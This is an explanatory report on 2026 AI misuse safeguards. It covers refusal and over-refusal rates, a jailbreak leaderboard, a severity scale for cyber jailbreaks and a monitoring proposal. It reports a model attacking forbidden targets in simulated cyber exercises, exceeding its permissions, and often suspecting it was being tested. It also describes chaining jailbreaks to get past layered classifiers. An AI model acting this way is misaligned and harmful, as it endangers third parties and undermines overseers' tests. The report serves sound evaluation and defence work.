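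SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, published figures on both kinds of mistake: answering requests that should be refused and refusing harmless ones. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3 percent of harmless requests, compared with 99 percent for Sol.

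OpenAI's own biology tests gave better results even without the classifiers: the model responded safely to at least 97 percent of dual-use and severe requests. The two sets of requests were different, and SecureBio may want a model to refuse some things that OpenAI permits. SecureBio has also noted that some of the answers a model gives are more dangerous than others.

AISI tested whether Astra would itself attack systems that were off limits during a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the institute simulated everything and turned off the cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt. Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It did so in 29.2 percent of simulations, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*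 (2026).

The instructions made a large difference. OpenAI's system card, published before AISI's report, describes attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI's own test, which used planted targets in a different exercise, had recorded no attacks. These results are compatible because a model can behave well in one situation and badly in another. Astra also often considered that AISI's exercise might be simulated, so it might act differently on real systems. These tests do not measure how well the classifiers would stop a malicious customer.

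Companies are easier to compare when one tester attacks all their systems under the same conditions. The research group FAR.AI did this in July, before Astra's release, and estimated the cost of reliably breaking each model's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300.

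### Grading a jailbreak

Counting jailbreaks gives the same weight to a trick that gets help with one old software flaw as to one that gets help with any attack. Anthropic has drafted a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. It adds up scores on the four criteria that Anthropic proposed after Fable 5's suspension: capability gain beyond existing tools, breadth, ease of use (Anthropic's "ease of weaponization") and discoverability. The score for capability gain is lower if an expert has to separate good results from bad ones.

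In a hypothetical case, a tester gets a model to search office door lock software for flaws, which the model's safeguards should prevent. The table shows how the rating would change over a year.

| Criterion | The tester reports it privately | Someone posts it online with a script | Free tools can find the same flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Medium: it finds flaws that scanners miss, but also many false leads | Medium | None |
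| Breadth | Low: it works on two types of flaw | Low | Not scored |
| Ease of use | Low: it takes skilled prompting and about 30 attempts | High: the script does the prompting | Not scored |
| Discoverability | Low: it took two months to find | High | Not scored |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three columns. When the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as informational. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that revealed it in December 2021, before other tools could find it, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

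Adding up scores can underrate a narrow technique. One that works on a single flaw gets 0 for breadth, even if thousands of hospitals use the affected software. Anthropic therefore lets reviewers raise the final level but not lower it.

Reviewers can also raise the level when several jailbreaks are more dangerous together, which matters for layered safeguards. For example, one technique might get a model to write a forbidden answer that the classifier then blocks, while another hides answers from the classifier but can't get the model to write them. Each might score 0 because it gives an attacker nothing on its own, but someone who combined them could get past both layers.

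In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released the first version of a common framework for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks. The forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kumari in *Explained*. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the framework to CVSS, a standard severity score for software flaws.

### A separate model for dangerous knowledge

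A 2024 proposal for preventing biological misuse combined training-data filtering with user verification, monitoring and bans. The developer would remove virology and related subjects from the general model's training data and check that the model knew little about them. It would then train a second version on the removed documents and offer it separately to verified users. Several other models would monitor requests to this version, and people would read the most suspicious 0.1 percent. The provider would ban and report anyone who appeared to be making a weapon.

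An anonymous user who disguised a harmful request as harmless would gain little, because the general model would lack the restricted knowledge. Verified users could access that knowledge, but the provider would know who they were.

The monitors would not need to be very accurate if making a weapon took many requests. Suppose they catch each harmful request with a probability of 5 percent and an attacker needs 100 answers. The chance of catching him at least once is

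1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

or 99.4 percent. This again assumes independence. If the monitors recognise one attacker's disguise in 20 every time and never recognise the other 19, the chance stays at 5 percent however many requests he sends. The proposal would test for this by asking experts in biology and language models to get about 50 varied requests past the monitors.

The proposal also assumes that a few answers would not be enough for an attacker. In its plans for Astra, OpenAI similarly expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with biology. But a more capable model might give dangerous help in a handful of answers. In cybersecurity, a single working exploit could be enough, and developers cannot easily remove hacking ability from a model that has to write software. The proposal therefore does not recommend a separate model for cybersecurity.

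In 2026 leading providers more often gave different users different permissions on the same model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI also gives approved biology organisations more freedom with its ordinary models. Astra scored 57.8 percent on a virology test with its classifiers off, not counting questions it refused. This was the highest result SecureBio had recorded. An anonymous user who gets past Astra's refusals and classifiers can reach virology knowledge that the 2024 proposal would have kept out of the general model.

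With one model, the provider can correct an overly broad filter without retraining the model, as Anthropic did for Fable 5's biology filter, and a student can ask ordinary questions about viruses without applying for access. The separate model would protect better against anonymous attackers, but only if data filtering worked on models as large as Astra, which nobody has shown publicly.

### Reading a safety claim

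Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a 1.4 percent chance that a single attempt will break the chemical-weapons safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version dated 17 November 2026. But iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so readers can infer little from the figure about a patient attacker's chance of success.

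The table applies seven questions to OpenAI's claim that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of cybersecurity jailbreaks.

| Question | What to look for | The 91.5 percent claim |
|---|---|---|
| What is the rule? | A definition of what the system should refuse | OpenAI's own cybersecurity policy, which permits some dual-use work |
| Which users does it cover? | The product, type of account and language | None exactly: OpenAI tested the model without the classifiers that customers encounter |
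| Who is the adversary? | Skill, time, money and access | Automated attackers that wrote fixed prompts and did not adapt to Astra's answers |
| What is the rate? | What the testers counted, the margin of error and the rate of false alarms | The share of attacks refused, with a 95 percent interval of 88.4 to 94.4; false alarms need a separate test |
| Who measured it? | Whether outsiders chose the attacks and graded the answers | OpenAI |
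| When? | The date and the version of the model and safeguards | September 2026, before GPT-6.2 Astra |
| What happens on failure? | Which other layers remain, and how quickly the provider responds | Classifiers may block the answer, account review may find the user later, and a team is on call at all hours to investigate new jailbreaks |
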